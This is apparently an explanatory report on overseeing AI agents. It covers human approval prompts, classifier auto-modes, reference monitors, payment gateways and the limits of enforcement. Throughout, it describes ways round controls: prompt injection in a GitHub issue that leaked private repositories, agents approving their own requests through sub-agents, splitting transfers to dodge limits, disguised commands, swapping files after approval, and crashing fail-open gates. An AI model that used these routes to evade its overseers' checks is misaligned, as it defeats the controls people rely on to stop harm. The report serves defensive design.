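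Better information also takes longer to read and leads to more mistaken refusals. Suppose one of the invoice agent's 200 weekly payments is fraudulent and a clerk performs like these volunteers. Compared with the short prompt, the consequence display would stop one more fraudulent payment about every three weeks. Each week the clerk would also refuse about 12 more legitimate payments and spend almost an hour longer reading. If each mistaken refusal takes ten minutes to sort out, preventing one more fraud takes nine or ten hours of work. That is worthwhile if the fraud would have cost 5,000 euros, but not if it would have cost 50.

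A real clerk would probably do worse than the volunteers, because real fraud is rare. People who saw the short prompt refused 45% of harmful requests when half of all requests were harmful, while Anthropic's testers stopped 13.6% when a whole session contained one dangerous prompt. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people who had to approve or block each action of a simulated assistant blocked about 60% of the unrequested ones, which made up 7 of the 18 actions they saw. The tasks and participants differed too much to prove that rarity is the cause. Still, results from an experiment full of violations may not carry over to a year of ordinary payments.

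### Oversight that only looks safe

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments. Green argues that the evidence suggests people can't do what these policies ask of them. The policies nevertheless legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms, he argues, because officials can point to the human overseer instead of fixing or abandoning the algorithm. They also let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility when something goes wrong. Similar harm could follow if a finance department assures auditors that its invoice agent won't pay a fraudster because a clerk approves every payment.

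The approval studies support Green's claim about people's abilities, at least for rapid approval of single actions. His claim about legitimacy is harder to test, because it requires knowing whether an agency would have rejected the algorithm without the promise of oversight. Yan offers a small piece of evidence about individuals. Participants reported high control under all three permission designs they tried, even though the designs differed considerably in how many unrequested actions they blocked, so their sense of control was a poor guide to how well they were protected.

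Human approval can be worth keeping even where it performs badly. A clerk who stops one bad payment in seven is better than no check, provided nobody relies on the clerk to stop the other six. The danger is that the company raises the agent's limit to 50,000 euros because "a human approves everything". Green proposes that an agency first show that the algorithm is appropriate and that evidence supports the planned oversight, then submit both claims to public review. Article 14 of the EU AI Act is less demanding. It requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias but sets no minimum share of errors they must catch.

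A company could produce its own evidence fairly cheaply. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output and checking whether the overseer finds them. The finance department could slip two fake payments a week into the clerk's queue, with software that blocks them even if the clerk approves. After six months it would have about 50 results, enough to tell a clerk who catches most errors from one who catches almost none. The fakes might also keep the clerk alert by making bad payments less rare.

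### Fewer decisions, more time and the freedom to refuse

Wang, Li and Tian (2026) reply to this kind of pessimism in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, arguing that approval of agents' actions needs the same treatment that browser warnings received. Most people once clicked past warnings about insecure websites, and some concluded that the warnings were useless. Researchers instead simplified the wording, showed the warnings less often and made the safe choice automatic, and people began to heed them much more.

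Asking less often can catch more. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer whose attention runs out, and compares a system that refers 5 actions a day to a person with one that refers 500. The second has more oversight and the worse outcome. The testers' rates give a feel for the numbers. Suppose a clerk who sees every payment stops 5% of the bad ones, but would stop 17% if software picked out a short list. Reviewing the list catches more as long as it contains at least

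$$\frac{0.05}{0.17} \approx 29\%$$

of the bad payments. If the list holds a tenth of all payments, the software only has to be about three times better than chance at choosing them. Both results are poor in absolute terms, though. Even a perfect list would leave 83% of the bad payments to get through.

Yan's experiment also suggests that showing people fewer prompts isn't enough to make them block more unrequested actions. For one group, a model approved 8 of the 18 actions and referred the other 10 to the participants, including all 7 unrequested ones. These participants blocked 54% of the unrequested actions, no better than the 60% among people who saw all 18. The reduction may have made little difference because 18 prompts are too few to tire anyone.

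People avoid making larger decisions. Yan asked a third group to set standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the actions came up later, they approved two thirds of the unrequested ones they were asked about, and overall this group blocked the fewest unrequested actions. For private data, 23 of 35 people chose "ask", although "never" wouldn't have interfered with the task, which didn't need any. But they didn't know that when they set the rules, and the categories were broad.

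This matters for lifecycle decisions because a mandate is a set of standing rules. A head of finance who marks every kind of payment "confirm" has signed a mandate but left a clerk to decide nearly everything in it. The participants had no software background and were supervising an imaginary day, so a professional might do much better. Still, it would be a mistake to assume that people who are bad at small approvals will be good at large ones.

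More review time seems to help, though none of these studies varied time alone. In Hossain and colleagues' study, participants who had more to read took longer and approved fewer harmful requests. But those who saw the consequence display did slightly better than those who saw the log, and took less time, so how people use the time probably matters more than how long they take.

How freely a person can refuse depends on how refusing affects them. A developer who rejects a command delays her own work, and a clerk whose manager counts cleared invoices has a reason to approve them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends that overseers have the expertise to evaluate the output and don't benefit from its approval. The options on the screen matter too. After a person rejects one command, the agent may immediately propose a variant, so *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends letting people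 rule out a whole approach as well as a single action. The 2026 Singapore Consensus notes that Amazon's Bedrock Agents lets a person change the details of an action before it runs. These ideas are sensible, but there is much less evidence about them than about what the approval prompt should contain.

### Who decides when a classifier approves

Anthropic responded by taking most of the approvals away from people. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans on 14 August 2026, and *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes a later version in which interactive sessions start in auto mode on every plan. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps on three plans. Wang and colleagues had found in April that none of the 21 agent products they examined relied on a model alone to judge whether an action was safe, but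 that no longer describes the field accurately.

How well the classifier works depends on the kind of danger. Anthropic reports that it blocked 89% of clearly dangerous commands but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an early version on tasks that deliberately left the permitted scope unclear, and 81% of the actions that overstepped that scope went through. More than a third of all actions that changed something were file edits inside the project, which the classifier never examines. Among the actions it did examine, it missed 70% of those that overstepped and blocked 32% of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues stress that their tasks differ from ordinary use, and nobody has tested people on the same tasks.

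A model can struggle to judge how much a user has authorised, because only the user may know. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. In one case, it took a request to "clean up" some work as consent to overwrite the work's history. Wang and colleagues argue that better models will still lack information that the user never gave. They also warn that an attacker who can mislead the agent may be able to mislead a guard built from a similar model. Anthropic tries to prevent this by showing the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's actions, not the agent's explanations or the results of its tool calls.

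The user's instructions therefore carry more authority than before. In a test for *Ajar* (2026), auto mode allowed every call when the user's message contained the instruction to make it. A careless instruction at the start of a session can now authorize an action the way a careless click used to, and it may authorize many actions instead of one.

The agent's authority still comes from the principal, but the classifier decides in each case how far it extends. Anthropic writes the fixed part of the classifier's instructions and the default rules. The user or the company can name trusted systems, add prohibitions and make exceptions. The classifier should never approve some actions, such as sending secrets outside, so a person who wants one has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or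 stops if no user is present.

People still decide the task, the rules, the exceptions and what to do when the agent gets stuck. They also decide whether to use a classifier, though anyone who never opens the settings gets the default. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Some lifecycle decisions also moved to the classifier. When Claude Code tries to start a sub-agent, the classifier checks the request. By default, it also blocks the agent's attempts to change its own permission settings. If the invoice agent worked this way, a model would decide whether it could create a helper, and the head of finance would have decided only to let a model make that decision. That is defensible for a helper that reads one document, but if the helper had a bank token, she would be relying on the classifier not to treat "get these invoices paid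 today" as a request for a second agent that can move money.

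## How structural enforcement is built and what tests of it show

A classifier can misjudge an action, and so can a tired clerk. For its most important limits, a company can instead put a program with fixed rules between the agent and everything the agent can affect. Computer scientists call such a program a reference monitor. James Anderson described the idea in a 1972 report for the US Air Force, and *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) applies his three requirements to AI agents' tool calls:

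- Every access passes through the monitor.
- The parties it restrains can't tamper with it.
- It is small enough for people to verify that it works.

### Meeting the three requirements

Covering every access is hard because agents can use side routes, like the agent that wrote its own program to send email. *Kairos* (2026) points out that a monitor on tool calls detects only the actions an agent declares. It therefore isolates the agent and puts the monitor where data enters and leaves. The agent has no other channel, so it can't avoid the monitor by choosing a different tool.

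A monitor also has to determine what an action will do. *Tether* (2026) addresses this problem for agents that type commands into a terminal, where the text of a command often doesn't reveal what it will change. One component infers the command's effects and another applies the policy. The formal verification covers the policy component. If the first component wrongly infers that a command only reads a file, the policy component will apply its rules correctly, but to an incorrect description of the command's effects.

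The monitor has to run where the agent can't tamper with it, for example under a separate account or on another machine. *Agent Authenticator* lists exploits from 2025 and 2026 in which settings files in a code repository bypassed coding agents' trust prompts. These safeguards ran inside the agents and could be disabled by content the agents read.

A small monitor is easier to check, but people can still miss its faults. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested a control system of 1,635 lines of Python and 17 policy rules, which one person could read in a day or two. Jing found four defects, all by running tests rather than by reviewing the design. *Agenra* (2026) offers stronger assurance because its developers proved properties of the functions in its core using Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The proofs don't cover the Python code that passes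 calls to the core, or how outside tools behave.

### Least privilege and separation of duties

Least privilege, which means giving each program only the access its task requires, reduces the number of things a monitor has to get right. *Agent Authenticator* recounts a 2025 incident in which someone hid instructions in a public issue report on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. An agent read the report, copied the contents of private repositories and published them. It could do this because a single token gave it access to every repository its user could reach. A token limited to the public repository would have prevented the theft, even without a monitor.

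Such broad or lasting credentials are common. *Agent Authenticator* cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers that connect models to tools, which found that 53% relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens. Under least privilege, the invoice agent would hold no bank credential. A separate payment gateway can hold the credential instead, and the company can cancel the clerk's old token.

Separation of duties means that no party can complete a sensitive act alone. *A Reference Architecture for Integrating Agentic AI into Enterprise Software* (2026) applies it to share trading. If a trade would break the fund's rules and someone has requested an exception, the software holds the trade until a person with the right to override the rules approves it. That person can't be the one who submitted the trade. In *L3M*, one agent builds a program and another runs it but can't change it.

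An AI agent's requests have to be approved by someone the agent can't create, instruct or impersonate. Requiring a separate approver isn't enough. Jing cites a warning that agents can approve their own requests by routing them through one another. For example, if the invoice agent could start a sub-agent with the right to approve payments, it would in effect be approving its own payments, even though each one involved two parties.

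Record-keeping needs the same separation. *Proof of Execution* (2026) assigns planning, authorising, carrying out and recording an action to different parts of the system. If the part that plans an action also carries it out and writes the record, the record contains only that part's own account of what happened.

### A payment of 7,000 euros

Suppose an approved supplier sends an invoice for 7,000 euros, which is above the invoice agent's limit of 5,000. With a well-built payment gateway, the payment could go as follows:

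1. The agent requests a payment of 7,000 euros to the supplier's account, with the invoice number as the reference. It has no bank credential, so it can only send the request to the gateway.
2. The gateway compares the request with the mandate, finds that the amount is too high and refuses. It tells the agent, which might otherwise mark the invoice as paid.
3. The gateway stores the refused request and sends it to the head of finance. It builds her approval screen from the stored request, not from the agent's description of it.
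4. She compares the request with the invoice and the purchase order, then signs it on her phone. Her signature covers the payee, the amount and the reference, so it amends the mandate for this payment only.
5. The gateway checks her signature. It also checks that the supplier is still on the list, the invoice is still unpaid, the weekly limit allows the payment and nobody has suspended the agent.
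6. The gateway marks the approval as used and sends the stored request to the bank.
7. A log that the agent can't edit keeps the request, the refusal, the approval and the bank's answer.

Storing the request matters because an agent that had to resend it after approval could send a different one. Pollishetty and Cargill built a gateway that runs only the stored call (*Approve What, Exactly?*, 2026). They argue that systems usually treat an approval as a second login check, which can confirm that somebody pressed a button but not which payment they meant to approve.

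*Agenra*, too, marks an approval as used before the tool runs. If the connection to the bank then fails, the head of finance may have to sign again. But if the gateway sent the payment first and crashed before marking the approval as used, the agent could use the same approval to pay the supplier again.

The agent could avoid the procedure by making two payments of 3,500 euros. To prevent this, the gateway could add up all payments for the same invoice. It would have to get the invoice number from the accounting system, because an agent that supplied the number itself could give each payment a different one.

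### PunkGo's pipeline

PunkGo, the program from *Right to History* that lets only humans create agents, is an actual implementation of several of these steps. Its central part, which the paper calls the kernel, takes each submitted action through a fixed sequence:

1. It checks that the agent is active and that the action is within its boundary, a list of the targets it may change and how.
2. It calculates the action's cost in "energy", a budget that limits how much each agent can do.
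3. It reserves that amount.
4. It checks that the details have the right format.
5. It charges the agent.
6. It adds the action to the log.
7. It returns a receipt.

Some actions need a person's approval. When the kernel detects one during the boundary check, it reserves the energy the action needs, logs the request and pauses the action. The agent can continue with other work while it waits. If the person approves, the action goes through the whole sequence again, so the kernel will detect whether somebody has since deactivated the agent or withdrawn its authority. The agent loses 20% of the reserved energy if the person refuses or the request times out, which discourages it from sending people many requests to test what it will be allowed to do.

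The re-check relies on a marker that keeps the kernel from holding an approved action again. An obvious attack is for an agent to put this marker on its own request. PunkGo may well reject such a request, but the published tests don't include this attack.

The log uses a Merkle tree. The kernel computes a hash of each entry, which is a short code that changes if the entry changes. It then combines the hashes in pairs, and the results in pairs again, until a single hash is left. Changing any old entry would change this final hash, so someone who had kept a copy would notice. To prove that an entry belongs to the log, the kernel supplies one hash for each level of the tree. For 10,000 entries with 32-byte hashes, the proof takes

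$$\lceil \log_2 10{,}000 \rceil \times 32 = 14 \times 32 = 448 \text{ bytes}$$

*Right to History* claims five invariants, which are properties that should hold whatever the agents do, and reports a test of each:

| Invariant | Meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Append-only | Old log entries never change | Changing one of five entries directly in the database produced a detectable mismatch |
| Completeness | Every action that is within bounds and has enough energy gets an entry | Of 20 actions, the kernel recorded all 15 permitted ones and refused the other 5 |
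| Integrity | The final hash always matches the log | A separate program confirmed all 10 proofs |
| Boundary enforcement | An action outside the agent's boundary never enters the log | All 7 scenarios had the expected result |
| Energy conservation | No agent's balance falls below zero | With a budget of 100 and a cost of 15, six actions succeeded and the seventh failed |

The paper supports the invariants with proof sketches, not machine-checked proofs. In the sketch for boundary enforcement, the kernel runs the boundary check first and can reach the later steps only if the check succeeds. This argument about the design is convincing, but it assumes that the code follows the design. The tests could reveal a gross mistake in the code, but they cover only a few dozen actions that the developer chose.

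PunkGo is fast enough for most companies. In tests on a desktop computer, read actions took a median of about 0.7 milliseconds and other actions about 1.3, and the kernel handled about 400 actions a second. If a hundred agents each made 200 payments a week, the kernel would need less than a minute to process a week's payments.

A more practical weakness is that the kernel doesn't log actions it rejects for being out of bounds. If the invoice agent tries 500 times to change the supplier list, the log will show none of the attempts. They also seem to use no energy, because *Right to History* describes the kernel checking boundaries before it reserves any. That would undermine the paper's claim that energy use makes such probing self-limiting.

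### Whether the gate stops the act or only the record

In PunkGo, an agent runs a command and then submits the result to the kernel, which checks the submission and adds it to the log but doesn't run anything itself. The submission has to include a hash of the command's output and its exit code, which shows whether the command succeeded, and both exist only after the command has finished.

If a command that deletes a folder requires approval in PunkGo, the person gets the request after the folder has been deleted. Refusing keeps the result out of the log but doesn't restore the folder. For a change to a file, an agent could in principle submit the planned content first and wait for the receipt before writing it, but PunkGo doesn't force it to wait.

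PunkGo enforces its rules structurally for entries in its own log, energy budgets and the authority it records, but only procedurally for actions in the outside world, a limit *Right to History* acknowledges. The log can still be useful as evidence. If a bank statement shows a payment with no matching log entry, somebody bypassed PunkGo. An agent also can't later change what it claimed in the log.

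A gate can stop an act only if whatever performs the act requires proof of authorisation. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a system that issues a signed token for each action it authorises. The token is valid for that exact action, and the program that carries out actions refuses any request without one. If the authorisation system fails, the action is denied.

Fatmi reports that none of 10,000 direct calls without a token succeeded, and that a million duplicate requests caused no double executions. But the paper also reports 99.93% coverage in normal operation, defining coverage as the share of attempts that did not run without a valid token. This means about 7 in 10,000 attempts ran without authorisation, which is hard to reconcile with the other results. Fatmi attributes the gap to faults introduced on purpose during the tests. The tests used Fatmi's own executor on one computer, so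 they don't show whether a company could make its bank, email server and cloud provider all demand such tokens.

### Approval with a passkey

The 7,000-euro payment depends on the head of finance's signature, so the agent must be unable to produce it. *Agent Authenticator* proposes that people sign with passkeys, which many already use to log in to websites. A passkey is a pair of linked cryptographic keys. The private key creates signatures, usually after the person confirms with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. Anyone with the public key can check the signatures. The paper recommends passkeys that stay on one device, because some others can be copied to other devices.

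When the head of finance sets up the agent, software shows her the mandate in plain language and she signs its hash with her passkey. Existing passkeys can do this unmodified, because in a normal login they sign a random number from the website, and here the hash replaces that number. The agent then uses its own key for routine actions. A separate program holds this key, and the model never has access to it.

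A sensitive action needs a new signature from her passkey. The signature covers the hash of a record that names the service, the exact action and the mandate, and includes a counter and a number that the service accepts only once. An approval for 7,000 euros therefore doesn't work for 7,900 euros, for another bank or a second time.

A valid signature shows that somebody who could use the head of finance's passkey approved a record with that exact hash. It doesn't show that she approved it herself, since her assistant may know the PIN. It also doesn't show that she read the request or recognised a danger in it. *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (2026) similarly notes that a ledger can't establish that an approver understood a decision.

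She may also have seen something different from what she signed. The secure hardware signs a hash of the payment, but separate software displays the payment to her. If malicious software on her phone shows 700 euros and submits the hash of a 7,000-euro payment, the signature is still valid. Pollishetty and Cargill's gateway stops the agent from writing the approval text, but the company still has to trust the phone that displays it.

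*Agent Authenticator* describes a design that has not been fully implemented. It estimates that the design would have blocked three of five past incidents and limited the damage in the other two, but these are judgements based on reading incident reports. Its threat model excludes attackers with administrator rights on the developer's machine and people who knowingly approve harmful actions.

### Instructions compared with checks

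Several experiments compare telling a model the rules with enforcing them in separate software. *SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues, 2026) used 200 real incidents from a financial organisation's security team. Two models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, proposed a response to each incident from a list of five actions. Isolating a computer from the network or restoring it after an attack required approval. For each incident, each model planned once with the policy in its prompt and once without, for a total of 800 plans.

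| Model | Plans with a violation, no policy in prompt | Plans with a violation, policy in prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 47% |

The policy text helped one model slightly and made the other much worse. Barbieri and colleagues don't establish why. Rules about restoring computers may have reminded Claude of an action it would otherwise have left out.

A program with fixed rules then removed every action that lacked the required approval. It deleted 466 actions, of which 431 would have restored a computer and 35 would have isolated one. The plans still included just as many of the steps that human analysts had taken, so the checks did not seem to make the plans worse.

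That result was close to inevitable. The analysts' records contained no restorations, so deleting restorations from the models' plans couldn't remove a step that an analyst had taken. Only the models had proposed the 35 isolations, too. The experiment shows that the program reliably enforces a rule that a prompt doesn't, but it gives little evidence of how much harm enforcement does when an unapproved action is the right one. And since the models only wrote plans, it doesn't show whether an agent could have carried out a removed action by another route.

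Jing's experiment used 313 cases, including 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations and 122 attempts to get a dangerous operation past the controls by disguising it, for example by writing a protected folder's name in an unusual way. In the system under test, one component drafts an action, another allows or refuses it, a third runs it, and a fourth reviews the log. Each approval can be used only once and applies only to the exact bytes of the file that will run.

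For comparison, Jing gave three models a prompt that required explicit approval before any dangerous action, and had each model judge 150 of the cases five times. The models let through 78% of the openly dangerous operations and 95% of the disguised ones. Even with settings meant to minimise randomness, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 49% to 71% of cases.

These figures need a large correction. Jing assumes that an agent can approve its own requests, and so counts "ask a person" as letting the action through, even though the prompt told the models to ask. GPT-6 Astra, for example, has a 100% failure rate on disguised operations, although it answered "ask" in about 33% of all its calls. It chose to run the action in the other 67%. Only a fifth of the cases were ordinary tasks, so even if it chose to run all of those, it also chose to run at least 59% of the rest without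 asking. The prompt worked some of the time, but not nearly often enough to protect a bank account.

The separate controls did much better on the 117 disguised operations that could actually run:

| Controls | Operations that got through |
|---|---|
| None | 115 (98.3%) |
| Fixed rules applied to the command's text | 51 (43.6%) |
| The full design without a sandbox | 36 (30.8%) |
| The full design with a sandbox | 9 (7.7%) |

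The sandbox, an operating system feature, restricts where a program can write. It stopped 27 operations that every other control had missed, including some that used an unusual path to a system folder. Rules that examine text have to recognise every way of writing a path, while a sandbox acts when the program tries to change the file. Without the sandbox, four times as many of these operations would have got through, even with an elaborate approval system.

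The 7.7% comes partly from a model of how the sandbox should behave. When Jing ran the operations against the real sandbox, 5 of the 66 that provided a fair test (7.6%) took effect. The rates are close, but none of the five was among those the model had predicted would take effect. One of them deleted a file on another disk volume, where the sandbox blocked writing but not deletion.

Jing also found defects. An early version tied approval to a description of the action, not to the file that would run, so swapping the file after approval deleted a decoy in two of seven attempts. Another defect let an agent reuse an approval. A third lost log entries when several programs wrote at once, and with eight writers about 31% were missing. Jing fixed these, and checking the file's bytes before running it raised the share of blocked tampering and credential attacks from 61% to 90%. A company should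 therefore try swapping files after approval and reusing approvals in its own system before relying on it.

### What gates do to task success

Controls can also stop an agent from doing its job. Jing's full design refused 6 of 54 ordinary tasks (11%). The rules had allowed all six, but the sandbox used a different list of permitted folders. Keeping the two lists the same would probably prevent many of these refusals, though Jing didn't test that.

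*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) found that gates can instead help agents succeed. It used a benchmark in which an agent serves airline customers and must follow the airline's policy. The agent's tools carry out any correctly formatted request, including cancellations the policy forbids. In 78% of GPT-4o mini's failures, the database ended up wrong without any error message.

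Reddy and colleagues added four gates, each of which checks a proposed change against one policy rule and the current database. When a gate rejects a change, it gives the agent a reason, and the agent can try something else. Across 50 tasks with five attempts each, GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. In a repetition with 15 new attempts per task, the gain was almost the same, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent, with the share of tasks on which it would succeed five times in a row rising from 8% to 26%.

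The success rate rose mainly because this benchmark counts a forbidden change as a failure, so preventing one gives the agent another chance. In one task, a customer gives false information to get a cancellation. Agents with the gates handled it correctly in all 16 attempts, compared with at most one in 16 without them, because the gate checks the booking record rather than the customer's claims. Blocking a mistake doesn't always lead to a good result. In another task, the same gate kept blocking the agent, and it failed all five times.

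GPT-5.2, a stronger model, improved from 61.2% to 71.6%. The 95% interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points, and Reddy and colleagues haven't repeated the test. They also wrote the gates for the same tasks they tested them on. They didn't try repeating the four rules more forcefully in the prompt, so it's unclear how much of the gain depends on the gates.

Gates didn't help where the tools already refused forbidden requests. In a similar test with an online shop, success fell from 62.5% to 57.8% with gates, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of the drop came from a faulty gate that blocked corrected requests.

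The gates varied widely in quality. The cancellation gate blocked 161 changes, all of which would have been wrong. The baggage gate blocked 42, but the correct solution required 40 of them. Its rule was as deterministic as the others, so it repeated the same kind of mistake. Before letting a new gate block changes, a company could run it for a few weeks in a mode that only records what it would have blocked, and have someone who knows the policy check the list.

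The gates are also set to let an agent's request through if they crash, so that a programming error doesn't block legitimate work. But this lets anyone who can crash a gate get past it. That may be an acceptable risk for an airline's baggage records, but a payment gateway should fail closed, blocking requests when it crashes.

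## What structural enforcement cannot guarantee

Even a payment gateway that never crashes can approve a payment that the head of finance would have refused. It applies only the rules people have written, using only the data they have connected to it, and at least one person can switch it off.

### Rules that a machine can check

Some rules translate into software almost word for word. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026), a paper on AI agents in cars, uses the rule that turning on the air conditioning should close any window more than 20% open. The software checks each window's position and closes any that are more than 20% open.

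Permission to "read project logs" is harder to enforce. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* points out that the operating system needs this permission translated into file paths, credentials and network connections. If the translation is too broad, the agent can read things nobody meant to include, and if it is too narrow, the agent can't do its work. The paper calls this the most difficult security problem and leaves the general translation from meaning to enforcement unsolved.

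*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, explains why it is difficult to translate a written policy into enforceable rules. A rule such as "do not share sensitive data" depends on what counts as sensitive, which varies with context and can't be expressed in formal policy languages. A correct translation would permit exactly the same actions as the original text in every situation the system can reach. No program can check this with certainty, because the text is ambiguous. The text may also differ from what the organisation needs. *PolicyBank* (2026) distinguishes the policy as written from the policy required, and says a gap exists if they differ on even one action in one situation.

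A formal policy can be valid code and still not match the written policy it was translated from. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) used a language model to translate written policies into 714 formal ones. All 714 compiled when a fixed grammar constrained the model's output, compared with 682 without the grammar. Compiling shows only that software can enforce the policies. The paper separately measures whether they match the original text.

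In *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), a model turned customer-service policies into rules that block an agent's tool calls, and some of the rules were defective. "Authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two lookup tools the agent needed for authentication. Another rule would have required the customer's approval just to check a flight's status. Simple automatic checks found structural defects like these in 29 of 79 proposed rules for an airline and 7 of 53 for an online shop. With the corrected airline rules in force, the share of the agent's changes that broke the policy fell from 66% to under 3%.

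Those percentages also depend on how the policy was translated, because NOMOS counts violations against a formal version of it. One clause requires the customer's confirmation, and the agent's original violation rate was 37% instead of 66% under a more lenient reading that accepts confirmation for a batch of changes.

A company can write its most important limits from the start as amounts, account numbers and dates, which software can check without interpretation. This works well for the outer limits on the invoice agent, but it doesn't establish whether a particular invoice is legitimate.

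Testing a translation also helps. In *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026), one model translates a manual into formal rules, another writes test cases from the same manual, and both revise their work until the two agree. Anand and colleagues say that agreement is some evidence of a correct translation, but not proof. Two models could also misread the same sentence in the same way.

### Facts that the checker never sees

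Suppose a manager asks an agent to share everything in the onboarding folder with a new engineer. The folder holds a handbook, a set-up guide and a "Team Reference Sheet". The sheet contains pay guidance that only HR and management may see, but neither its name nor anything else the agent sees indicates this. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), by Wu and Gong of the software company Atlassian, gives this example. It uses the term "policy-invisible" for actions that a user has asked for and that look reasonable, but break a rule because of a fact the agent can't see.

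The study included 60 tasks in which the obvious action would break a rule and 60 similar tasks in which it wouldn't. Five models attempted all 120, and people reviewed all 600 results. The models broke a rule in 286 of 300 attempts at the risky tasks (95%). The prompt told them to be proactive and not to ask unnecessary questions, which probably raised the rate. With the company's general rules added to the prompt, violations fell to 122 of 300 (41%), but the rate for individual models ranged from 25% to 85%.

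Wu and Gong then compared two automatic checkers on the 304 violations in the first set of results, including 18 from tasks meant to be safe. A simple checker that checked only visible content caught 122. Their own checker, Sentinel, also had a database of who each person was, who could see each document and what the agent had read earlier. It caught 267 and wrongly blocked or questioned only five harmless results.

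This database was complete because Wu and Gong had built it along with the tasks. In a separate simulation, where the full database was enough to catch every violation, they deleted people and documents from it at random:

| Share of people and documents left in the database | Average share of violations caught |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 87% |
| 50% | 52% |
| 0% | 20% |

Deleting just the best-connected outside contact lowered the share by 23 percentage points. The exact numbers come from one imaginary company, but real databases are rarely complete, and improving the rules doesn't compensate for missing data.

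For the invoice agent, the missing fact might be that a buyer has emailed a supplier to reject a delivery worth 3,000 euros. The account is listed, the amount is permitted and the invoice is unpaid, so the payment gateway pays. The company can connect the gateway to the purchasing system and tell buyers to record disputes there, but the control then works only if buyers follow that procedure promptly.

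Sentinel deals with some gaps by asking for clarification when its data is incomplete, but a checker can ask only about gaps it can detect. It can't detect a dispute that nobody recorded, for example. Wu and Gong add that users who have to confirm an action often don't know which files are sensitive either.

### Permitted steps that add up to a forbidden result

*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example in which a model has to transfer $2,000 despite a limit of $1,000 per transaction. Without tools, the model declined and cited the limit. With tools, it proposed two $1,000 transfers and made both.

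The invoice agent's gateway can prevent this by adding up all payments for the same invoice. But a supplier who knows about the 5,000-euro limit can bill a 13,500-euro job as three invoices of 4,500 euros, each with its own number. The gateway allows all three payments, and the head of finance never sees a job she would have wanted to decide on herself. The agent has done nothing wrong and might not notice that the invoices belong together.

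Kaptein and colleagues respond to this sort of problem by checking each action against what came before it. They write a policy as a function

$$\pi(A, P, s^*, \Sigma) \in [0, 1]$$

where $A$ is the agent, $P$ the steps it has taken so far, $s^*$ the action it proposes and $\Sigma$ a record shared by all the company's agents. The result is the probability that the action would violate the policy. Many useful policies only return 0 or 1. For example, the gateway could refer a payment to the head of finance if it would bring the total paid to that supplier in the last 30 days above 5,000 euros. She would then see the second invoice of 4,500 euros.

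She would also hear about honest suppliers. A caterer who sends a 1,500-euro invoice every week would reach 6,000 euros with the fourth invoice. A seven-day window would avoid interrupting her about the caterer but miss split invoices that arrive eight days apart. No window is right for every supplier, so she has to choose between more interruptions and more missed splits.

Rules over sequences have other costs:

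- The software needs a running total for each supplier, and every agent that pays suppliers has to use the same total. In the product that Kaptein and colleagues describe, the shared record can lag slightly, so the software may miss violations when many agents act at once.
- All work depends on the checking software, which Kaptein and colleagues say must fail closed where regulations require the guarantee.
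- The record of past steps contains much of the sensitive data that the rules protect, so it needs protection of its own.
- Rules can block more together than anyone intended. Kaptein and colleagues combine the results of several policies as $1 - \prod_j (1 - \pi_j)$. If 20 policies each give an action a 5% chance of being a violation, the combined figure is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%.

That last formula treats the policies' errors as independent and their results as real probabilities. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet has enough labelled examples to calibrate those probabilities. They also assume that agents don't deliberately plan around the rules. An agent that knew the supplier totals could spread its payments to stay just below the threshold.

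Their paper reports no experiments, and two of its three authors work for the company that makes the product. Anand and colleagues provide some evidence that rules about sequences of actions can work. Their software enforces requirements such as checking the distance before booking a trip. With it, the share of tasks that GPT-5.4 mini completed correctly in all five attempts rose from 62% to 77% on one set of tasks and from 21% to 40% on a set of online-shop tasks. These rules came from manuals that already stated the required order, and writing such rules is easier than foreseeing every harmful combination.

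### The person who can change the gateway

Structural controls on an agent are only as strong as their trusted base. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* includes in that base the operating system, the isolation mechanisms, the policy and the monitor that applies it. People can weaken any of these, for instance when an administrator writes a policy that allows too much or a developer introduces a bug.

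This suggests an argument that structural control is only procedure one level up:

1. For every structural control, somebody is able to change or remove it.
2. Either a rule is all that restrains that person, or another structural control does.
3. If it is another control, somebody can change that one too, and the chain has to end somewhere.
4. So every structural control ultimately depends on people who follow a rule that they could break.

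An administrator at the company can switch off the gateway's signature check. The company could require two directors to approve any change to the gateway, but then only rules and the law would stop the directors from approving a bad change.

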